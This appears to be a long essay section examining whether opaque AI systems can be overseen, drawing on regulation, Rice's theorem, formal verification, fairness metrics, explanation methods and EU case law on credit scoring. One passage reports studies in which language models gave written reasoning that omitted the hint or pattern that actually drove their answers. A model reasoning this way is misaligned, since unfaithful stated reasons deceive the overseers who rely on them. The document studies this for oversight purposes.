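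A self-driving car consists of layers, with driving software on top of an operating system, computer hardware and the vehicle itself. Héder compares it to a machine made of DNA that plays perfect noughts and crosses as long as its chemistry works. If the chemicals deteriorate, the machine may still produce moves, and nothing in its algorithm can reveal that they are wrong. Driving software could similarly steer a car into conditions that damage the hardware it runs on. Even when nothing breaks, processors slow down to avoid overheating, so a car may recognise the same scene better on a cool day.

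He also imagines two driverless cars that differ only in colour. The grey one has more accidents than the yellow one because pedestrians don't see it as easily, although the designers never thought of paint as part of the driving system. A pedestrian may also jump the same way the car swerves to avoid her.

Some of these causes have little to do with opacity as Burrell or Creel describe it. Pedestrians would be just as unpredictable if engineers could easily understand the car's neural network. This strengthens Héder's case against the Moral Machine, since better interpretation methods would not close the gap, but it gives premise 2 less support than it seems to. In the paint example, investigators find the cause by comparing accident rates, without looking inside the software.

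Héder himself recommends this kind of investigation. He concludes that the ethics of design is much more empirical than it looks, and that engineers should test systems with people to find out which ones people feel they can predict. Tests will always miss some rare situations. He therefore holds that designers cannot settle a car's moral behaviour at the design stage, but he does not claim that it is impossible to find out how the car behaves.

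### Developers whom regulators cannot find

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives a lawyer's version of the argument, in which the trouble starts before a system exists. Nuclear plants and car factories are large, expensive and easy to find. AI development, by contrast, can be

- discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure;
- diffuse, because the people working on one component may live in different countries and belong to no common organisation;
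- discrete, because different people may build the components at different times without coordinating; and
- opaque, because the inner workings may be secret and hard to reverse-engineer.

Scherer illustrates diffuseness with scikit-learn, a free machine-learning software library. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it, and on a single day that month people in at least four countries contributed. None of them could know which products would later include their work. By contrast, he writes, a car's makers, suppliers and mechanics all understand how its roughly 30,000 parts interact.

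Only opacity bears directly on premise 2, and by opacity Scherer mostly means secrecy. He suggests that legislators could require companies to publish their code and specifications, or reduce the liability of companies that are more transparent. Publication does not remove the opacity that comes from scale, as the vendor's unreadable parameters show. The other features would obstruct a regulator even if every program were clear, because the regulator has to find the developers before it can question them.

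*Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary on Scherer's article published by the think tank IEET, judges diffuseness and opacity to be the most serious of the four problems. Diffuseness calls for international coordination, which has a poor record on climate change and nuclear weapons. Scherer was more hopeful because he expected large companies, which regulators can find, to do most of the important work. He was right about the most capable models, but some developers publish their models' parameters, which anyone can then modify at home, so development becomes diffuse again after release.

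He concludes that regulation is hard. He proposes an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable whether or not they were at fault. Even a developer the agency didn't know about would therefore have a reason to be careful.

### Decisions that need reasons

In *Rational Opacity*, a May 2026 United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala uses the title phrase for the condition in which the most consequential decisions in public life come from processes that nobody, including judges and engineers, can fully explain. If no one can say why a system refused someone a loan, a benefit or parole, that person has no real way to appeal. Marwala admits that human institutions have always been opaque too. But people can question a flawed human judgement and eventually overturn it,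 whereas a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day, too many and too fast for ordinary appeals.

This overstates how much an appeal depends on the model's reasoning. The refused applicant can win her appeal by showing that a credit bureau confused her with someone else. As a remedy, Marwala wants regulators to govern the process and not just the outcomes. This makes sense if "process" means the procedures around the model, since governing the computation inside the network would require the very knowledge he says regulators lack. His examples, which include technical audits and clear rules on who is responsible, are mostly procedures of this kind. If that is what he means, he rejects the conclusion that no one can oversee these systems.

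The legal scholar Simon Chesterman comes closer to accepting the argument for some decisions. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, he sorts opacity much as Burrell does and finds that only "natural" opacity, which comes from machine learning, is new to the law. One example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its programmers could not explain. Secrecy and technical complexity are familiar problems, since courts can order disclosure and call experts.

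Chesterman thinks good results can justify natural opacity in some fields. Doctors may prescribe a drug that has succeeded in clinical trials even if nobody knows how it works. But courts must assess each case individually, and the legitimacy of a sentence depends partly on how the judge reached it. He concludes that people may have to either accept that some machine decisions have no explanation or keep machines out of certain decisions.

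Many of his examples of the damage opacity does come from the older kinds. Volkswagen wrote software that cheated emissions tests, and Uber wrote an app that recognised likely regulators and limited what they could find out. Engineers at both companies understood the code perfectly well. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was a trade secret when the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a sentence that had relied partly on it. (The court required a written warning about the program's limitations in future cases.)

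Amazon's program for screening job applications is a better test because it learned from ten years of data. It learned to mark down women, and Amazon shut it down after programmers noticed. Its opacity therefore did not prevent people from judging it unacceptable, though it may have prevented them from repairing it. D. S. Battistoli, a reader who commented on Schliesser's essay, says Amazon repeatedly adjusted and retrained the program without getting rid of the bias.

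Even a ban is a form of oversight, since part of an overseer's job is to judge whether a system is acceptable. A regulator that forbids opaque models in criminal sentencing has made that judgment without understanding any of them. If premises 1 and 2 were both true of some system, that might be a good reason to prohibit it.

Opacity is more of an obstacle to correcting a system after an accident. Schliesser notes that investigators learn from plane crashes by reconstructing them from flight recorders and wreckage. Language models have no equivalent recorder. Investigators may be able to establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster but not which instructions or internal states produced it, so they may not know what to change. But he also quotes the philosopher and turbine specialist George Smith, who observed that crash investigators sometimes guard against a possible cause just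 because they cannot rule it out. This is expensive, and it would be more so for a language model, where the possible causes are countless. Schliesser himself thinks language models intensify existing problems of governance without creating a new kind.

### Inscrutability as a choice

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll attacks premise 2 in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He argues that calling a system incomprehensible is a category error, because it treats the machinery as the thing that needs explaining and overlooks the people who chose to use it. Those people must have had some reason to think the system suited their purpose, and others can examine that reason.

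Kroll borrows terms from logic to describe two ways of understanding a system. One can define a set intensionally, by a rule for membership, or extensionally, by listing its members. Intensional understanding of a system covers what its designers wanted it to do, how they tried to achieve this, and why they chose that approach. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and effects.

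For the refused loan, intensional questions would include who decided that the model should predict default, what alternatives the vendor considered, and how the vendor knows that the model meets its requirements. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. A competent reviewer would reject the model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could easily exploit the rule by dressing up. The reviewer needs to know that clothing is an input and what the model is for, but not how each parameter works.

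Extensional understanding can reveal what designers missed or concealed. Kroll's example is an audit of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which compared the program's scores with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll therefore considers inscrutability a choice. Aircraft are extremely complicated, yet their makers give strong guarantees of safety because they design for it. Kroll calls it malpractice when a company applies machine learning to a pile of data without asking what the results should capture, and so ends up with a system it doesn't understand. He also rejects the comparison of algorithmic harm to pollution, which treats the harm as an unforeseeable side effect, because it excuses the failure in advance.

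Kroll and the defenders of premise 2 mean different things by "how and why". If someone asks why the applicant scored 23, the answer might be a chain of multiplications, which the vendor has, or the patterns in her application that the network responded to, which nobody knows. If someone asks why the lender uses this model to refuse people, the answer is a purpose and some test results. Premise 2 is true if it refers to the patterns, but not if it refers to the purpose. The two sides therefore disagree about premise 1, because the argument works only if oversight requires knowing the patterns, and Kroll denies that it usually does.

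However, Kroll's claim that information about design decisions is always available is too strong, because he also describes teams that never thought about what their system should capture. An investigator of such a team will find no good reasons for its decisions, because there weren't any. Calling this malpractice assigns blame, but it does not make the system easier to understand. Kroll also concedes that audits are never guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism, and that researchers had not settled how to test learned models from the inside. He called the question of what counts as responsible enough to avoid a charge of malpractice "almost entirely unexplored".

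### Models without a single purpose

A credit-scoring model has one job, and its vendor can test it on past loans. General-purpose models have no single task to test, since users ask the same chatbot to draft contracts, identify rashes and repair software. Jonathan, a commenter on Schliesser's essay who works in operations research, sees this as the basic difference from earlier models, which developers trained to answer a particular question well by a known measure.

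This weakens both of Kroll's kinds of understanding. Perhaps nobody ever decided that the chatbot was fit to identify rashes, in which case there is no decision to examine. Measurement becomes harder too, because good performance on contracts is poor evidence of good performance on rashes, and nobody can list all the uses in advance.

Kroll could reply that the decision has merely moved to someone else. A bank that installs a chatbot to answer mortgage questions has a definite purpose, and can write requirements and test the chatbot against them. Regulators are used to working this way. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators had spent years before ChatGPT applying employment, credit, housing and other sector-specific rules to predictive systems. Some people who regard generative AI as a normal technology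 want to strengthen these frameworks instead of starting again.

That works for the bank, but less well for a person who opens a chatbot at home, because no organisation has chosen what she will use it for. It also does not work well for an agent with broad instructions, which chooses many of its own intermediate steps. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behaviour, although it had built and tested them.

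Kroll could still argue that the developer chose to release the model for every purpose and should answer for that choice. That is reasonable, but a developer can be responsible for a model without understanding it. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for general-purpose models than for the scoring model, especially where nobody has narrowed the general-purpose model's use.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

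The claim that oversight is impossible might seem to have mathematics on its side. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can determine what programs do. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, and let $C$ be any set that includes some computable functions but not all of them. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program $p$ and always determine correctly whether

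$$\varphi_p \in C.$$

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect fairness checker. Given any lending program, it would determine whether the program ever gives different answers to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Now take any program $a$ and any input $i$, and write a new lending program $t$ that

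1. runs $a$ on $i$ and ignores the result, and
2. then approves every man and refuses every woman.

If $a$ never stops on $i$, $t$ never reaches its second step. It gives no answers, so it never gives two people different ones, and the checker must pass it. If $a$ does stop, $t$ discriminates and the checker must fail it. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether $a$ stops on $i$, for any $a$ and $i$. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

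The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible program, including contrived ones like $t$, but a bank needs a verdict on just one model. People can often prove things about a particular program, sometimes easily. In a logistic regression, for example, if the weight on debt is not negative, more debt never lowers the predicted risk when the other inputs stay the same. Checking that one weight proves this for every possible application.

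Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking an ordinary neural network that scores loans, because the network performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, and the application form allows only finitely many inputs. In principle, a checker could try them all. But a form with ten fields and 1,000 possible entries in each allows $10^{30}$ different applications. At a billion a second, checking them would take about 30 trillion years. This makes brute-force checking intractable, though not impossible, and a cleverer method might not need so much time.

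Agents that write and run their own programs are closer to Rice's general case, but developers can still limit how long an agent runs, or refuse to execute any code that comes without a proof of safety. A regulator could similarly require vendors to supply a proof with their products. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a computer can check a finished one mechanically. Such a rule would exclude some safe programs whose makers couldn't find a proof, which is often acceptable. Kroll likewise says that designers can avoid the mathematical limits on analysing software by building systems that are easier to examine.

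### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for this suggestion to be realistic for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes.

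Fuzzing can only sample a program's possible inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that researchers converted existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved the programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

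Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, which no person will ever read, and no one can explain in detail how Claude came up with them. But Rocq, a program for checking proofs, can verify every line, so people can trust these results even though the model that produced them is opaque.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, and they assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux. Héder had made the more general point in 2020 that a proof about one layer of a machine holds only while the layers beneath it work properly, and that engineers have only statistics about hardware wear.

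The libraries are also ordinary software, not learned models, and "does not crash" is an unusually clear requirement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write from a software verification company, observe that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Claude proved that the code for one part of the Linux kernel conformed to a published technical standard, but there is no such standard for fairness.

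### Can anyone specify an ethical requirement?

Some fairness requirements are easy to state and prove but don't prevent unfair treatment. A lender might require that two applications differing only in sex always receive the same score. If the form doesn't ask about sex, the proof takes one line. Yet Alcarva's logistic regression also excluded sensitive attributes and still treated a marginalised group worse.

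The lender could instead require that the disparate-impact ratio, which compares approval rates, never fall below 0.8. This requirement is equally precise, but whether it is met depends on the applicants as well as the model. Suppose the model approves 60 of every 100 applicants in the group and 75 of every 100 others, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Then a factory that employs many members of the group closes, their incomes fall, and the model approves only 45 of every 100. The ratio is now 0.6, although the model's parameters are the same. No proof about the model could have ruled this out, so the lender has to keep measuring the ratio.

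Precise requirements can also conflict. Kroll notes that the disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS follows mathematically when groups have different arrest rates and a score must mean the same risk for everyone. Suppose police later re-arrest 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B. A program labels 60 people in A as high-risk, 36 of them correctly, and 30 people in B, 18 of them correctly. The label means the same risk in both groups, since 60 per cent of those who receive it are re-arrested, and the program identifies 72 per cent of future re-arrests in each. But it wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in A who are not re-arrested (48 per cent), compared with 12 of 75 in B (16 per cent).

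A developer could prove that a program satisfies either idea of fairness on these data, but no proof can show which one a court should prefer. Kroll accepts that turning values into requirements is an open problem, and that choosing between conflicting values is a political matter. Scherer is more pessimistic and thinks human values are nearly impossible to define precisely. He quotes a textbook example in which the best solution for a machine told to minimise human suffering is to eliminate humanity, so proving that the machine would achieve its goal would not show that it was safe.

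With learned models, it is also hard to state formally what a proof should show. Proving that a car never drives at a pedestrian would require a formula that is true of exactly those camera images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers train neural networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write that formula. Similarly, nobody can write the formal definition of a cruel or misleading answer that would be needed to prove that a chatbot never gives one.

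Developers have better prospects with procedural requirements, which Kroll also wants designers to include. A law may require certain steps to come before others, or require that a person have a chance to contest a result. The lender can enforce such rules in the ordinary software around the scoring model. A developer could then prove that this software never sends a refusal before an employee has opened the applicant's file, whatever the model does. The proof would not show that the employee considered the file. To test that, the lender could give employees some files in which the model is known to be wrong and count how many errors they catch.

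## What an overseer needs to know about an opaque system

A lender can test whether its human review works by counting how many planted errors its employees catch, without learning anything about how the model computes a score. Much of the information that overseers use is of this kind, which casts doubt on premise 1 of the argument, that overseeing an AI system requires knowing how and why it produces its outputs.

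In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) consider something transparent when a given audience can obtain and understand enough relevant information about it for a given purpose. They add that complete transparency of an algorithm isn't always necessary and may not be enough, since overseers may also need to know about the organisation that uses it.

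### Explanation, justification and reliability

Suppose the refused applicant, who scored 23 per cent against a cut-off of 20, asks the lender to account for its decision. The lender could explain the output by showing what in her application led the model to 23. It could justify the refusal by arguing, for instance, that her file is accurate and that debt is a legitimate consideration. Or it could show that the scoring process is reliable by pointing out that about 23 of every 100 past borrowers with her score defaulted.

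A lender can have any of these without the others. If it tells an applicant that the model lowered her score because of her postcode, the explanation may be correct but make the refusal harder to defend. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) likewise notes that in explainable AI (XAI), an explanation that correctly shows a model to be biased is still faithful.

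Reliability doesn't settle her case either. If the scores are accurate, 77 of every 100 applicants who score 23 would have repaid, and the lender refuses them all. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways in which such a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. Let $y = 1$ if the applicant would repay, let $p(x)$ be the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold that this probability must exceed, here 0.8. The refusal is normatively incorrect if $y = 1$, because the lender wants to lend to people who repay. It is epistemically incorrect if $p(x) > \tau$, because the lender has then misjudged what her characteristics imply. The lender knows neither $y$ nor $p(x)$, so it approves her only if

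$$\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau,$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is what her file says about her. If 23 per cent is her true risk, the refusal is epistemically correct, and there is still a 77 per cent chance that it is normatively incorrect.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Like Chesterman, the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque systems with drugs. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long put reliability ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be harmful. London concluded that regulators should concentrate on whether a system is accurate at a well-defined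 task.

The comparison with drugs is good but limited, because a drug is a fixed molecule, whereas a vendor can retrain its model next month. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients who take the drug. Developers often test a model only on old records, which show whether its predictions would have been correct but not what happens when people act on them.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops the case for reliability into a general theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one that tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. The theory does not require anyone to trace the system's steps. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because makers apply the laws of optics, trained observers use the instruments, and other scientists can dispute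 what the observers report.

Durán lists three types of evidence for reliability, which he calls reliability indicators. The last column of the table applies them to the refused loan.

| Type of indicator | What it includes | What a lender could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, benchmarks, validation, treatment of errors, past success or failure of similar methods | Accuracy on recent loans, including loans from other regions |
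| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, links to accepted concepts and theories | Credit specialists who chose inputs with a known bearing on repayment |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant communities | Outside researchers or supervisors who have re-tested the model |

Durán asks for more than technical performance because of cases like a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from ID photos. They used more than 1,850 photos and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found a real pattern in the original data. Durán replies that crime is a social and legal category and that the network has no connection with what criminologists know about crime. However well the network performs, nobody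 has grounds to believe that a man is a criminal because of the distance between his eyes.

Durán also thinks that looking inside this network would not help, since the functions that computed an output cannot justify believing it. That conclusion seems hasty. Evidence that the network relied on facial expression, for example, would have been a good reason to reject it, and he concedes in a footnote that an explanation method might in principle show whether a network uses scientifically relevant features.

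Some of Durán's own indicators seem to need this sort of knowledge. Researchers used the BenevolentAI system to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán considers its outputs better justified than those of an imaginary twin that only analyses data, because the real system contains graphs of known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. To give a system credit for this, someone has to know how it represents its subject. Nobody yet knows this in any detail for a large neural network, so overseers have to rely more heavily on test results.

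An overseer needs to know the limits of a system's test results. A system can be right nearly always and still make what Humphreys calls statistically insignificant but serious errors. A scanner may misread only one image in 10,000, but that is a serious fault if the misread images always show the same kind of treatable tumour. A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. An accuracy figure is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which patients or borrowers it describes or when it was measured.

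### Does trust require interpretability?

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) examines why people want interpretable models. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises, in medical terms, three of the reasons she discusses. Doctors who don't understand a system's reasoning may be unable to justify accepting its advice, detect discrimination, or resolve a disagreement with it.

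Krishnan answers that interpretability is only a means to these ends, and that other means are often available. Test results can justify following a system's advice. Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination, as it did in Alcarva's lending data. When a doctor and a system disagree, the hospital can check which has usually been right in similar cases.

Gim takes the opposite view in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. Using Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned, Gim argues that many explanation methods make the computation more visible but do little to settle what the network has learned. On this view, strong forms of "explanation-based trust" require access to the learned structures that produce the outputs, and predictive reliability alone is not enough.

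These positions conflict less than they appear to. Gim describes trust that rests on an explanation, which seems to require a good one. Krishnan asks whether overseers need that kind of trust. The answer depends on whether tests can find the faults an explanation would reveal.

Testing an opaque system's accuracy doesn't always show an overseer whether it is safe to use. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated these patients as urgent cases and gave them intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, some would probably have died. Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. The researchers discovered it because one of the models consisted of readable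 rules, including one about asthma.

Krishnan could correctly reply that anyone could find the same fault in an unreadable network by entering a patient's details twice, once with asthma and once without, but they would first have to think of checking asthma. The strongest reason to want an interpretable model is that reading it can expose problems nobody thought to test for. This reason applies mainly to developers and auditors, who are looking for unknown faults, and much less to a patient who wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis.

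### Contesting a decision

People who have lost a job or a loan need different information. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", their ability to speak up for themselves effectively. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that she considers the ability to contest decisions central to self-advocacy. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service work after he did badly on personality tests. To argue that this was discrimination, he needed to know that the tests had counted against him, and proof that the hiring software was accurate for most applicants would not have helped.

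Huang and Grote distinguish explanations for contesting a decision from explanations with two other purposes. One is to justify using a model at all, which concerns everyone it might affect. The developers and the organisation using the model have to show that it is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that competent experts have checked. The other is recourse, which means telling a person who was refused what to change to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. Someone who contests a refusal suspects it was wrong and has to find the error herself, often with information from an organisation that would prefer her not to.

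### A counterfactual explanation with numbers

A counterfactual explanation describes how a system's output would have differed if certain inputs had been different. Such explanations are the standard way to give people recourse, and many writers hope they will also help people contest decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017, partly because a lender, for example, can find them by running the model on altered inputs, without interpreting it.

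Suppose a lender calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{income in thousands} - 2 \times \text{missed payments}$$

and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores $12 - 4 = 8$, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 35 she would have scored $14 - 4 = 10$. With one missed payment fewer she would have scored $12 - 2 = 10$. Either change would have got her the loan.

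Both statements are true, and she can act on them, but neither shows that the score is fair. A second lender could use the same formula but add 2 points for men. She would still score 8, and the lender could truthfully give her the same two explanations without mentioning that a man with her income and record would have scored 10.

Choosing explanations to suit the decision-maker is called explanation hacking, a term Huang and Grote take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It is easy because every decision has many true counterfactuals. Those that help with recourse change something a loan applicant can alter, such as her savings, while those that expose discrimination usually change something she can't, such as her race. Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough to find discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only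 her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations to try. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, so that the lender no longer chooses all the questions.

Recourse is harder to provide when the formula is more complex. In this formula, every income above 35 also passes, and the applicant's age makes no difference. In a neural network, an income of 35 might pass while 38 fails, or the advice might no longer hold once she is two years older. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding information about when an explanation holds. In its example, people who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have a balance below $5,000 would get the loan after saving about $10,000 more.

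### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods give only weak grounds for overturning a decision, even to someone whose intuitions are correct. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a lender would accept someone almost identical to an applicant it rejected. If people that similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the rejection.

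Other evidence should persuade a lender by its own standards. The simplest is evidence of an error in the applicant's file. If one of her two missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name, her correct score is 10, and the lender's rule requires it to approve her. She may also have evidence about something the form didn't cover, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from training the model again. As the perceptron example showed, arbitrary choices in training can produce equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Suppose the vendor trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 60 of them are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. Either way, a model produced like this has at least a 40 per cent chance of misjudging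 her:

$$P(\text{error}) \ge \min(0.6,\, 0.4) = 0.4.$$

She can learn this without anyone interpreting the model's parameters. The result holds only if her file is accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Agreement among the models would prove little, since all 100 could share the same mistake.

Huang and Grote require less evidence, only enough to trigger a review. A counterfactual showing that the applicant would have got the loan as a man clearly meets that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues might not count it as evidence of an error, because they deliberately leave aside objections to the lender's principles. If men repaid more often, a lender that gave them extra points could be epistemically correct, and the objection to its rule would be moral or legal.

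### How faithful are the explanations?

A counterfactual explanation is at least true of the model if the lender ran the model to obtain it. Many other post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, only approximate the model's behavior. The popular method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum $g(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$ to the results. The weights are then used to explain what mattered. They are misleading if the model behaves very differently from a weighted sum near this applicant.

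The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Her argument still allows for a short, accurate statement about one decision, such as "an income of 35 would have passed". But there is considerable experimental evidence against approximate explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites findings that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the output is the same. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanation methods, but report a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained networks. In other experiments, empty explanations raised people's stated trust about as much as genuine ones, and some explanations made users defer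 to the machine more.

Defenders of AI explanations argue that an explanation can help a doctor without replicating the model's reasoning, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced its output. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs.

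This is an argument from reliability, since it recommends explanations on the ground that people who use them make better decisions. It works for X-rays, where someone can eventually establish whether there was a lesion. Even there, a hospital should run its own trial, because Jesus and colleagues found in 2021 that people sometimes did worse with explanations than without. The argument offers little to a refused borrower, who has one case, no chance to learn when the explanations mislead, and may spend a year correcting the wrong thing.

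Lenders also have to decide which reasons to give, even when the model is perfectly readable. US law requires them to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the official examples permit different ways of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Both comparisons are faithful to the formula, but they can produce different reasons. Suppose people who just pass earn 35 on average and have missed two payments. Compared with them, the woman who scored 8 loses 2 points for income and none for missed payments, so the principal reason is her income. If applicants in general earn 31 and have missed one payment, she loses 0.4 points for income and 2 for missed payments, so the principal reason is her payment record.

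Language models can also state reasons for their answers. They generate these reasons the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons describe how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and supported wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

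Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but an overseer can run the same test on any model by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

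### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

CK, the customer who could not get a ten-euro phone contract, had already won in an Austrian court in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the court found that this did not let her understand her score. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the firm's explanation sufficient, so CK went to court again.

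The Vienna court consulted an expert, who said the firm would have to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let CK check this information, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the firm had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford ten euros a month.

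The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result, and that its main purpose is to let people give their views and contest the decision. Handing over the algorithm is therefore not enough, and a firm must explain its system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court hearing the case might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

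A separate part of the same article lets people see their data and check that it is correct. If a firm says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally justify refusing a request. If the assessment that led to CK being refused differed from the one the firm showed her, the firm had to explain the difference.

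Premise 1 is therefore false for CK under this law. She can contest the decision without knowing how the model computes a score, and an authority with the power to demand documents can examine what she cannot. The suggestion about counterfactuals is less satisfactory. A counterfactual based on the favourable assessment the firm showed CK would have been worthless. Even an accurate one can conceal discrimination, as in the case of the lender that gives men 2 extra points.

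### Doubts about the right to an explanation

Several recent papers doubt that legal rights to an explanation achieve much. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they formally satisfy the law but give consumers nothing they can use. Tools such as LIME mainly serve technical staff, and lawyers in earlier experiments did not know how to interpret the results. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that these rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match.

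Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert must do more than state that the expert decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit agency. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives this idea some legal support. According to SmarterArticles, the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 and let consumers request an explanation, human intervention and a review. They cover any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

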